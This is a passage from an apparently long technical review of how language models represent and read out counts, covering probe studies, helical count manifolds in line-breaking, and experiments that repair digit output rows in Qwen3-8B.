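Most of the remaining errors came from the partial counts, which were right in only 48% to 94% of cases. The models correctly added the numbers they had written in 86% to 100% of cases. A constant error rate per part does not explain the drop in accuracy on longer lists. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95% on lists of 11 to 20 items, which have about two parts, so the formula for step errors gives an accuracy of about 97.5% per part. At that rate, the model should score 86% on six parts, but it scored 24% on lists of 41 to 50 items. Some of the gap may come from adding more numbers. But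 the parts did not get longer, so the model must also have become worse at counting them, or at finding the right one, as their number grew.

Hasani and colleagues attribute the failure on undivided lists to the architecture rather than a lack of training data. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with further training on mathematics, make this doubtful. When bars divided the list but the prompt did not ask for written partial counts, it got 75% of lists of 41 to 50 items right, compared with 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. If the model followed the prompt and gave only the total, then a network of this size can count the parts and add them up in one pass. The researchers suggest that the specialised training changed how the model combines the partial counts.

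The method also depends on the experimenters, who drew the bars and chose parts that they expected each model to handle. The results show that models can combine short counts, but not that they would divide a long row correctly on their own.

### How much of the count a direct answer holds

The readout account of these failures depends on the count being clear before the model writes anything. Shan and colleagues measured how clear it is by averaging the hidden states for each count from 1 to 10 and assigning new states to the nearest average. Applied to the states at each record in the passage, this method gave the correct number of records so far 46% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 40% in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 10% by chance.

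They contrast Qwen's 46% with 98% for the items in its written lists. The 98% comes from 30 passages for which the model had written a complete, correct, numbered list, so the number was already in the text beside each item. Across all the lists they could analyse, accuracy was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma. The count is clearer in written items, but the improvement is much smaller than the main comparison suggests.

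The answer position matters more for the readout account. There, the same method recovered the total in 67% of direct runs for Qwen and 58% for Gemma, compared with 99% and 70% after written reasoning. If the representations of different totals overlap this much in direct runs, changing the output layer alone is unlikely to make the answers reliable.

The overlap comes mainly from the average states crowding together as totals rise. In Qwen3-8B, the average states for neighbouring totals were only about 6% as far apart for totals of 8 to 10 as for totals of 1 to 3, while the spread around each average shrank by only a third. In Gemma-4-E4B, the distance fell to 11%. In the earlier example of a head that attends evenly to a start token and the items, the gaps between neighbouring counts shrink to about 8% over the same range. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that averaging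 could produce this crowding without any build-up of noise.

These figures probably understate how much of the count is present in the hidden state. The nearest-average method used only 16 directions, and a trained classifier did better on the written lists, scoring 68% for Qwen instead of 59%. The tasks also differ from those that best support the readout account. For short lists of common words, the probes of Ait Hou and colleagues usually recovered the true count even when the model was wrong. A readout failure therefore remains plausible for short lists, but it is at most part of the explanation for records scattered through a long text. For letters arriving one per turn, nobody has yet checked whether the hidden states hold a running difference, though Xue and colleagues propose testing this by training a probe at each turn.

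## How counts are arranged inside a network

How well a network can use a count depends on how the hidden states for different counts are arranged. Averaging the hidden states for each count gives one point per count, and these points form a pattern. A probe can read the count from many such patterns, but each pattern makes some later calculations easy and others hard.

### Four possible layouts

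The simplest layout is a straight line, on which every item shifts the hidden state by the same amount. The counts 1, 2 and 3 might lie at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). A single weight is then enough to recover the count, and a probe fitted to small counts also works on large ones. But representing large counts this way requires either very large numbers or very small steps. Layer normalisation is a further problem because it keeps only the direction of a hidden state, so all three points become (1, 0).

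If the line instead runs to one side of the zero point, through (10, 1), (10, 2) and so on, each count has its own direction, but the directions get closer together as the count rises. The step from 1 to 2 turns the hidden state by 5.6°, and the step from 20 to 21 turns it by 1.1°. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* that normalisation after a single attention layer can bend the counts into an arc like this.

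A network could also give each count a separate direction, with 1 at (1, 0, 0), 2 at (0, 1, 0) and 3 at (0, 0, 1). This suits an output layer, which has one list of weights per number and can match each list to one direction. But 150 counts need 150 directions, and the layout doesn't represent their order, since 3 is as far from 4 as from 90. A probe trained without any 2s would not learn how to use the second entry and would misread every 2.

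Ait Hou and colleagues' results with list-length probes fit neither layout, because the probes worked on a length omitted from within their training range but failed on lists longer than any in that range. A curved path would explain both results.

When counts are arranged on a circle, each item rotates the hidden state by a fixed angle. At 36° per item, 1 lies at (0.81, 0.59), 2 at (0.31, 0.95) and 3 at (−0.31, 0.95). The same rotation adds one to any count, and normalisation does not distort the circle because every point has the same length. However, 3 and 13 have the same position, and no single weighted sum of the two entries gives the count, because both rise and fall as the count increases. Adding a third entry that grows with the count solves both problems and stretches the circle into a helix.

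Language models represent some ordered things as circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why months form a circle and historical years form a smooth curve. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, and the researchers prove that this regularity produces such shapes in word embeddings.

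The fourth layout is a path that curves through several dimensions, which puts more distance between neighbours without making any hidden state longer. With 150 counts and hidden states of length at most 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart on a straight line from −1 to 1 and 0.021 apart on a half circle. They are 0.076 apart if two entries of the hidden state go half way around a circle while two others go around two and a half times. The faster pair moves neighbours further apart but repeats its values every turn, so the slower pair is needed to distinguish distant counts that share those values.

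The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In this example, the dot product of two counts is −0.10 when they are 30 apart but 0.65 when they are 60 apart. A readout tuned to one count therefore also responds weakly to some distant counts.

### Counting characters to end a line

The most detailed study of such a layout, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. Models see many such lines in training, because they are common in source code, emails and court rulings. The model never has to output a number in this task, but to predict a break it has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. None of these quantities appears in the input, because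 tokens don't come with their lengths.

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

After the network's second layer, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. The researchers then averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve much like a helix. A linear probe does well even though the curve isn't straight, because the curve climbs steadily in one direction as it turns.

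The count is approximate. A second kind of probe, with one category per count, had a typical error of five characters. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would imply about the same error.

Gurnee and colleagues also split the hidden states into millions of features and found ten that follow the count. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ten features closely reproduce the averages for all 150 counts. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

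### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model uses the curve to compare the current count with the line width. A separate curve in the hidden state at each line break represents the width of the line that just ended. An attention head determines how much to attend to an earlier token by passing the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens through learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results. In some heads, called boundary heads, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

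To see why this works, suppose the count i sits on a unit circle at an angle of 2i degrees and the width k at 2k degrees. Their dot product is cos(2(k − i)), which is largest when i equals k. Rotating the counts forward by 10° changes it to cos(2(k − i) − 10), which is largest when exactly five characters remain. If the counts and widths lay on a straight line instead, the head could only multiply the two numbers. With five characters left, the product would be 150 for a text line of width 15 and 1,800 for one of width 45, so no single threshold would work for both.

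A single boundary head is not precise enough. The first one the researchers describe, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets and are most sensitive in other ranges. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which all these character counts have distinct positions.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random line break above a random other position 91% of the time.

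Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the directions that hold the count from one early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the researchers used a text that had reached 42 characters in a 50-character line and whose next word was "aluminum." At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average hidden state for the true count and added the average for a different count. Making this substitution in only six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

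The researchers also made the model miscount. Some of the heads involved normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in files that record code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, which had given a new line a probability of 0.79. Of 180 two-character strings, most left the line break as the most likely next token, and the most disruptive ones came mainly from code. The count goes wrong here because the network applies a pattern learned in training that doesn't fit the text, even though the input is complete and the network has a mechanism for counting.

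These results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a count needs one layer per item. Five heads in the first layer give an estimate with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Two layers are enough for a rough count up to 150. But an estimate that is off by five characters, though good enough for most decisions about a line break, would be a wrong answer to "how many characters?"

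The arrangement suits its purpose because the model only has to compare the count with other lengths. This mechanism doesn't turn a count of 42 into the token "42", so it could work perfectly in a model that fails when someone asks for the number.

Training on the task seems to produce the curve. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at a fixed width and found that the curve appeared just as the model's predictions became accurate. Deleting the count directions had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

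### The same curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of the Anthropic study on open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. Gemma 2 models did so 71% to 78% of the time and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters did so 61% to 68% of the time, but no GPT-2 model exceeded 20%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410m reached 63.8% and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 19.7%. The researchers suspect that the training data matters more, particularly how much wrapped text it contains.

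They then fitted linear probes at every layer and measured how much of the variation between the averages lay in the first three directions.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
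| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

All the models except GPT-2 showed a smooth curve with the counts in order. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also reports a helix in Llama-3.1-8B, again at layer 5. The layer where the count is most readable comes later in the open models than in Haiku, and is never one of the first two. Their curve is also simpler, with nearly all of its variation in three directions instead of six.

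A model did not always predict line breaks well when a probe could read its count. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, but the smaller model predicted only 36.1% of the breaks, compared with 63.8% for the larger one. The smaller model may have lacked a good way to compare the count with the line width. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the hidden states, so their results can't show which models use the curve.

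According to the online version of the study, published by the researchers' employer T-Tech, the points for Llama-3.1-8B turn by an average of 1.94° per character, or about 290° over a full line. But plotting the two main directions of variation against each other produces a large turn for almost any smooth path. These directions usually look like half a wave and a full wave, which together give a turn of up to 270°. A turn of 290° is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the count as an angle.

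Not every ordered quantity forms a clean curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four others in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. The sizes of numbers in a text were spread across four or five directions in no clear order, although probes could partly read them. For the depth of nested brackets, over 90% of the variation lay along one direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart, so this direction mainly separates tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them.

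### Crowding at large counts

For a question with only one right answer, such as "How many items?", the spacing between neighbouring counts matters most. In the 2026 workshop paper *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra compared small and large counts in two models with roughly 30 billion parameters. The averages for small counts formed clean, well-separated paths. Those for neighbouring large counts lay 3 to 6 times closer together, and their paths were less stable near the output. Even so, a linear readout could recover the count when the model's answer was wrong.

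Suppressing MLPs in late layers raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20%, which suggests that these MLPs had obscured usable information from earlier layers. Accuracy on low counts held steady, so the intervention did not simply push every answer upwards. Many high-count errors may have remained, since 20% was the largest gain.

Shaffy and colleagues found similar crowding in Qwen3-4B. They gave it sequences of 256 letters and asked how many were, for example, E. Every sequence had the same length, so a probe could not use prompt length to work out the count. In the final layer, the averages for neighbouring counts from 91 to 100 were 45% as far apart as those for counts from 1 to 10. The best probe gave the exact count 76.5% of the time for counts from 1 to 10 and 62.3% of the time for counts from 91 to 100.

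Dilution by averaging does not obviously explain the crowding in Qwen3-4B. At a fixed length, each extra E raises the share of E's by 1/256, whether it is the second or the hundredth, so a head that attends evenly would space the counts equally. Shaffy and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not directly predict the crowding either. It increased through the network, and the probe worked best on the output of the first layer. Later layers therefore seem to make the exact count harder to read, at least for a linear probe, even as they prepare the answer.

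### Why a probe can separate counts that the model confuses

Crowding can produce a wrong answer even if the hidden state still distinguishes the counts. In a hypothetical network, one entry of the final hidden state is 0.20 for a count of 2, 0.30 for 3, 0.80 for 12 and 0.82 for 13. For two consecutive counts, the output layer switches from the lower to the higher halfway between their values, and every 0.01 past that point adds 0.1 to the higher count's lead in logits.

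For three items, the entry is 0.05 past halfway, so "3" leads "2" by 0.5. For thirteen items, it is only 0.01 past halfway, so "13" leads "12" by 0.1. If the network also favors the lower number in each pair by 0.3, perhaps because lower numbers are more common in text, it will still answer "3" for three items but will answer "12" for thirteen. A probe trained only on counting has no such preference. With weights ten times as large, it also turns the 0.01 gap into a lead of 1.0.

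Probes trained on real networks need large weights to separate counts that are crowded together. In Qwen3-4B, a probe needed weights with an overall size of at least about 1,200 to give the exact count half the time, and about 1,700 to reach 65% accuracy. The output layer can't enlarge its weights as freely as a probe can, because it also has to predict other text.

An output layer can distinguish crowded counts as long as they stay in order, because it only has to score the right number above its neighbours. A probe that predicts the count with a single formula must also turn uneven gaps into equal steps. Shaffy and colleagues tested this kind of output layer in a tiny model with one attention head and a separate list of weights for each count. As the maximum count grew from 100 to 1,000, the weights stayed small, but the smallest margin by which the right number outscored the others shrank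 from about 0.001 to 0.000001. Training succeeded only after the researchers added an adjustable factor that magnified all the scores.

Crowding could therefore explain why the gap between probe and model often widens at high counts, as Khoshnoodi and Bargal found for repeated actions in real video clips. Garcia describes a different fault, in which the count has almost no effect on the digit scores, even when the counts are far apart.

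Crowding also limits how much a better output layer could help. In Qwen3-4B, even a probe trained for this one task got more than a third of the counts from 91 to 100 wrong. A new linear readout would therefore probably still make many mistakes unless the network also spaced its large counts further apart.

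## Whether the output layer can read the count

When the hidden states for different counts are close together, the output layer receives only a weak signal. If the count changed the hidden state only in directions that don't affect the digit scores, the output layer would receive no signal, and different counts would produce the same answer however far apart their hidden states were.

Suppose the final hidden state is h = h₀ + kc, where k is the count, c is the change that each item makes, and h₀ is everything else. If uₐ is the row for digit a, that digit's logit is

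uₐ · h = uₐ · h₀ + k(uₐ · c)

If c is at right angles to all the digit rows, the second term is always zero, and the digit with the largest uₐ · h₀ gets the highest score whatever k is. Researchers usually measure these angles by their cosine, uₐ · c / (|uₐ||c|), which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

Whether the output layer can read the count depends on how the digits' scores compare, so the cosine with a single row isn't enough to tell. For digits a and b, the count k affects the comparison only through k(uₐ − u_b) · c. A hidden state with two entries, (k, 1), is enough to show this, where the first entry is the count and the second is constant.

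| Row for "3" | Row for "4" | Cosines with the count direction | Scores for three items | Scores for four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (0, 6) | 0 and 0 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| (0, 5) | (2, −2) | 0 and 0.71 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 6 |
| (10, 5) | (10, 6) | 0.89 and 0.86 | 35 and 36 | 45 and 46 |

With the first pair of rows, the model always answers "4". With the second pair, it answers correctly both times, even though the row for "3" is still at right angles to the count direction. With the third pair, both rows point almost along the count direction, but the model again always answers "4" because each item raises both scores by 10. The count can change the answer only if it affects the digits' scores differently.

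### Nearly at right angles to the digits

Garcia looked for a hidden count of this kind in four open models, mainly Qwen3-8B. Each prompt was a short passage that mentioned several animals, followed by a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Passages of every length covered the full range of counts, so length alone did not determine the count. Linear probes read the count with an R² above 0.99 in most layers. For counts from 1 to 9, rounding a probe's prediction gave the exact number 98.7% of the time.

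The study then compared the probes' weights with the output rows for number tokens. The cosines had an average absolute value of 0.016, and this average did not exceed 0.032 in any layer. Small cosines are expected, because almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)), or 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. A measured baseline of random directions gave 0.013.

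A low cosine is therefore informative only when compared with the cosine for something the model does express. Garcia trained a probe for this purpose to read which token the model was about to predict. Its cosine was 0.115, against 0.035 for the count probe in the same test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a probe for the answer had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the rows for the letters A to D.

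These figures describe the probe's weights, which need not point in the direction an extra item moves the hidden state. The output layer responds to that movement, and the difference between average hidden states is a better estimate of it. In the last five layers, this difference had a cosine of 0.038 with the number rows, compared with 0.011 for the probe weights. The 0.038 is about three times the random figure, although Garcia describes all these values as close to random. Shan and colleagues also found that pushing hidden states along a fitted count direction changed few answers, and most of those changes were not in the expected direction.

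The output layer can also read the count when the digit rows are nearly perpendicular to the count direction. Suppose the cosines of the nine digit rows with that direction rise in equal steps from −0.032 for "1" to 0.032 for "9". The digit rows of Qwen3-8B have an average length of 1.455, and normalisation gives the hidden state a length of about 64. If each item moves the hidden state by 5 along the count direction and h₀ supplies suitable starting scores, the right digit has the highest score for every count from 1 to 9, but its lead is only about 0.03. Anything else that slightly raises another digit's score could therefore make the network miscount.

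Cosines from early layers are even weaker evidence, since later layers can move information into directions that the output layer reads. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) studied models that judge a speaker's emotion. Emotion was readable from directions other than those that separate the answer options, but replacing these other directions usually had little effect on the answer. In one test, the effect was largest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

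### Rewriting nine rows

If the output layer's digit rows cause the miscounting, changing them should be enough to fix the answers. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia retrained only the rows for "1" to "9", which contain 36,864 of the model's roughly 8 billion weights. Garcia also tried a repair earlier in the network, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on the attention heads.

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Garcia applied LoRA to each layer's query matrix, which helps determine where a head attends, and its value matrix, which helps determine what the head copies. Training adjusted 7.67 million numbers across the 36 layers and took 200 steps.

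The model was tested in three ways. In the first test, it had to choose among the nine digit tokens, so guessing would score 11%. In the second, it could choose any of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary as the next token. In the third, it wrote freely for up to eight tokens, and the first whole number counted as its answer.

| Qwen3-8B | Digits only | All tokens | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
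| Unchanged | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on attention | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The first column supports the readout account. The hidden states were the same before and after the row repair, so the better answers must come from information that the original rows did not use. Shuffling the retrained rows among the digits eliminated the gain. When the choice was limited to digits, the repair also raised accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% for letter counting and from 57.7% to 99.2% for list length.

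The 60.3% in the second column comes from a separate version of the repair that trained each digit to score higher than the strongest non-digit token. When Garcia trained the rows without that requirement, a diagnostic run scored 63.5% among digits and zero among all tokens. Part of the original problem in this column is that the digit rows are short. Their average length is 1.455, compared with 1.638 for the whole vocabulary, and the rows for a space and a line break are longer than 1.8. Doubling or tripling the length of the digit rows without changing their direction raised accuracy among all tokens from zero to about 26.5%. That matched the unchanged model's accuracy among digits in the same test, as expected, because scaling all nine rows equally mostly raises digits' scores relative to other tokens.

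Garcia also points out that digits never scored highest for 10,000 random hidden states. This adds little evidence, because nine digit tokens in a vocabulary of 152,000 would score highest only about 0.6 times in 10,000 by chance.

The repaired model scored zero when it wrote freely, which is a serious problem for the repair. The paper explains that the model starts with words such as "Let's see" and that the new digit rows have no influence until a digit is due. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one test with eight tokens the repaired model never wrote a digit, while the unchanged model wrote one in 99.7% of cases and was right 25.5% of the time. The new rows had evidently made digits less likely where the model would normally write them. When the researcher blocked all tokens except digits, the repaired model scored 59.2%.

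Rows that improve accuracy on one kind of prompt can reduce it on another. Rows trained on the artificial passages cut accuracy in chat format from 91% to 45.6%. Rows trained on more natural prompts gave 18.0% accuracy on the artificial passages, slightly below the unchanged model's 20.7%. The probe directions for the two kinds of prompt had a cosine of only 0.114, so there is probably no single count direction for the rows to line up with.

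### Why the repair stops at about 60%

The row repair was still much less accurate than the probe, which reached 98.7%. The repair's accuracy was above 90% for counts of 1 and 2, fell to 31% for 7 and rose to 72% for 9. Garcia attributes the decline to stronger competition from non-digit tokens, but these figures come from the test that allowed only digits, so other tokens could not compete. A simpler explanation is that a middle count has close neighbours on both sides, while 1 and 9 have only one.

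Training the rows by gradient steps instead of ridge regression raised accuracy from 56.7% to 67.5% in a repeat of the experiment. Changing 59 rows instead of nine gave no further gain. The paper concludes that the remaining gap is due to a limit set by the task. However, in another of its tests, a classifier trained on the final hidden states reached 100%. Such a classifier is also a set of nine rows, plus a constant for each digit, so better rows seem to exist, at least for the prompts in that test.

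The final hidden state may also hold a less precise count than the earlier layers. A single-formula probe at the last layer had an R² of 0.974, which implies a typical error of 0.42 if counts from 1 to 9 are equally common. If the errors also follow a bell curve, rounding would give the right count about 77% of the time. After the LoRA update, R² was 0.998 and the implied error was only 0.12. The update therefore made the count at the last layer more precise, in addition to turning an existing signal towards the digits. An explanation based on the output layer alone doesn't account for this gain in precision.

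### What the attention repair changed

LoRA is the only intervention in the table that works in free writing. Its 83.1% is the average of five training runs on a mixture of animal counting, letter counting and addition, with scores from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three runs on animal counting alone scored between 94.5% and 97.0%.

Garcia argues that the update succeeds because it routes the count to the digit rows. The main evidence is a logit lens result at the last of the model's 36 layers, where the right digit's median rank among all tokens was 55,980 before the update and 1 after it. But in another analysis in the same paper, the right digit ranked between 9th and 93rd in the unchanged model, depending on the count. The two analyses may have tested different prompts or positions, and the discrepancy makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

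A further experiment applied LoRA to different parts of the network, with one training run each.

| Part updated | Accuracy in free writing | Right digit's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Queries only | 67.0% | 14 |
| Keys only | 49.5% | 1 |
| Values only | 68.0% | 229 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| MLPs | 96.0% | 3,384 |

Garcia writes in a blog post that the aim was to prove that queries and values were the only right target, but that the result "showed the opposite". The paper still treats the mismatch between accuracy and rank as support for the geometric account. On this view, updating the MLPs helps by adding general capacity, while updating queries and values repairs the route to the output.

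The evidence that training worked by fixing the misaligned rows isn't convincing. The update with the best rank had the worst accuracy, and the one with the worst rank had the best. A model that writes the right digit 96% of the time must also rank it first when it writes it, so a rank of 3,384 can't be typical of the moments when it answers. That rank may be an average dominated by a few failures, or come from a position where the digit isn't yet due. The 63.5% for queries and values is also far below the 94.5% to 97.0% from the other runs on animal counting. The experiment shows that several kinds of training can teach Qwen3-8B to give correct counts, but not that they do so by fixing the misaligned rows.

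### A second study with the same diagnosis

Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a 2026 workshop paper on single-digit counting. They traced the count through the network with linear probes and a signal-to-noise ratio, and found that a linear probe could still read it at the final layer. The output layer's rows for the digits were at right angles to the directions that encoded the count.

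Sunnam and colleagues repaired the output matrix, whereas Garcia updated attention. They used what the probe had learned to guide a LoRA update that changed about 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. This raised single-digit accuracy by up to 80% across six models and, they report, preserved the models' general abilities.

The two studies agree on the geometry, and both found that changing the output layer helps, but they differ on side effects. Garcia's nine new rows stopped Qwen3-8B from writing digits freely. A small, guided change to the output matrix may disrupt the model less than fitting nine rows from scratch. The 80% is a best case, so we can't infer from it how a typical model performed. Both studies rely on probes and cosines, so their agreement doesn't show that the cosine measures the right thing.

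### Why digit rows might miss the count

Training adjusts an output row every time the model predicts a token. If pₐ is the probability the model gave to token a, and yₐ is 1 if a was the actual next token and 0 otherwise, then the row changes in proportion to

(yₐ − pₐ) h

Training moves the row for "3" towards the current hidden state when "3" comes next, and away from it when "3" had some probability but another token came next. Over many examples, the row ends up pointing towards the kinds of hidden state that precede a "3". Garcia argues that training does little to align the row with the count direction, because most of these states precede dates, ordinals and list numbers, and few hold a count.

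*Probability Signature* (2025) offers some general support for the idea that tasks shape these rows. In small networks trained on addition, the output rows for the possible sums came to follow the sums' numerical order.

The paper goes further and calls the right angle "a stable fixed point of the training dynamics", but the formula doesn't support this. The push on the row along the count direction is (yₐ − pₐ)(h · c), which depends on how much of the count direction is in the hidden state, not on the angle between that direction and the row. A counting example whose answer is "3" therefore moves the row for "3" even if it starts at 90°. Rare counting examples could explain why the rows moved little, but nothing in the formula keeps them at 90°.

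Garcia tested the explanation by training the nine digit rows on two kinds of prompt. After 3,000 steps on arithmetic such as "3+4=7", their cosine with the count probe had risen by only 0.0009, to 0.0096, and counting accuracy had fallen from 24.5% to 18.0%. Training on counting prompts raised the cosine from 0.0074 to 0.0280 and accuracy to 51.5%. Training the rows to output digits is evidently not enough unless the digits follow hidden states that hold a count.

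This test shows that training on counting examples can align the rows, but not that a shortage of them caused the original misalignment. Testing that would require comparing models whose training text contained different amounts of counting. The rows turned towards the count by little more than one degree on average, yet accuracy doubled. The resulting cosine of 0.0280 is still below the 0.032 that the paper treats as practically perpendicular. Such small angles evidently matter, so a low cosine alone doesn't show that the output layer can't read the count.

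### The output layer as a gradient bottleneck

The earlier layers could learn to move the count towards the digit rows, but their training signal has to pass backwards through the output layer. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that much of it is lost there. The error signal has one entry per token in the vocabulary, while the hidden state has only a few thousand entries. Across five model families, 95% to 99% of the signal's size lay in directions that the output layer cannot pass back to the hidden state.

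They also trained eight models with identical layers but output matrices of different rank, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training text. Garcia wondered whether the same bottleneck might explain the count's misalignment, since a network might learn to write information in a direction it never learns to read.

The bottleneck doesn't prevent the output layer from selecting the right digit, so any harm it does would have to come from training. Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden state with two entries is enough to give any chosen token the highest score. If the output matrix's rows are arranged around a circle, a hidden state pointing at one row gives that row's token the highest score. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the analysis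 from the top token to the probabilities of several likely ones.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that the gradient bottleneck is harmful. Lowering the output matrix's rank changes both the predictions and the signal sent back, so Murugan separated the two effects in small models. In one with 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the whole output matrix raised it by 0.180. Much of the damage in Godey and Artzi's experiment may therefore come from weaker predictions, but their models had 2 billion parameters, so the sizes of the two effects may not carry over.

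Murugan also points out that the "lost" part of the signal still trains the output rows. The digit rows therefore receive their full update, so the bottleneck can't explain why they fail to line up with the count. It also doesn't affect digits in particular in the signal that reaches the earlier layers. That signal moves the hidden state in proportion to the sum of (yₐ − pₐ)uₐ over all tokens, and when a model miscounts, the correct digit's row is one of the largest terms. The bottleneck may slow learning in general, but there is no evidence yet that it causes miscounting.

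### The same angle when the answer is right

If the angle causes miscounting, it should be different when models count correctly. Garcia's natural-language test provides the closest comparison. It used 540 prompts about dogs, tools, fruit and other items, written in formats such as stories, recipes and news reports. Qwen3-8B gave the right count 88.7% of the time. The probe's R² was 0.996 and its cosine with the digit rows was 0.015, nearly the same as the 0.016 for the artificial passages.

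The paper takes this as evidence that the bottleneck also occurs in natural text, because replacing the output with the probe's reading raised accuracy to 97.6%. But the cosine is the same at 14% and 89% accuracy, so it can't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, since the natural prompts used a chat format and allowed up to 15 tokens, but most of the correct answers still occurred at an angle that supposedly hides the count.

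The unchanged model's score also depends heavily on format in the artificial passages. When writing freely, it scored 7.2% in the main test, 38.8% with plain prompts and eight tokens, and 0.1% with plain prompts and 15 tokens. These tests differ in several ways, so some of the failures must reflect how the model begins its reply. In one result that does favour the angle, adding the chat format to the same kind of prompt raised the mean cosine from 0.0101 to 0.0152 and accuracy among digits from 48.8% to 65.5%. The angle may therefore track small changes in readability within one task, even though it fails as a general test.

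Addition is a useful comparison because it uses the same nine digit rows. Before any repair, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit in 93.3% of additions, and in 88.7% when all tokens competed. Retraining the rows for the all-token test lowered accuracy to 56.0%. The logit lens also gave the right sum 95% of the time, so the output layer reads sums well. These results suggest that addition does not show the bottleneck, although Garcia lists it among the tasks that do. It would help to know the cosine between a probe for the sum and the digit rows. If it were as low as the cosine for counting, a low cosine would not distinguish a task the model can do from one it can't.

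These results could be reconciled if the network holds the count in more than one form. A probe would find the most precise version, which may be nearly perpendicular to the digit rows, while the output layer would read a rougher version elsewhere. The logit lens at the last token supports this. It found the right number 41.6% of the time at layer 26, so part of the count does reach the digit scores. On average, it favoured the right number in 15.5 of 36 layers when the model answered correctly and in 2.4 when it answered wrongly. Whether the model answers correctly would then depend on how well the readable version forms, and the probe's angle would be a poor guide to that.

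### Measuring what separates the digits

A better test would look at the directions that separate one digit from another. The output layer's digit rows closely resemble each other in Qwen3-8B, with an average cosine of 0.735. Ait Hou and colleagues report a cosine of 0.865 between the rows for "1" and "2" in Qwen 2.5-32B. If those two rows are equally long, their difference is about half as long as either, and only movement of the hidden state along that difference can change which of the two digits scores higher. The digit rows in Qwen 2.5-32B are arranged in numerical order but don't separate cleanly into even and odd, so a simple even-number direction in the output layer doesn't explain that model's preference for even answers.

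In Garcia's test on finding the largest number in a passage, whether the digit rows appeared related to that number depended on the measure. A probe for the largest number had an average cosine of 0.019 with the individual digit rows, no higher than chance. Its cosine with the direction along which those rows are ordered was 0.088, which is weak but far above chance.

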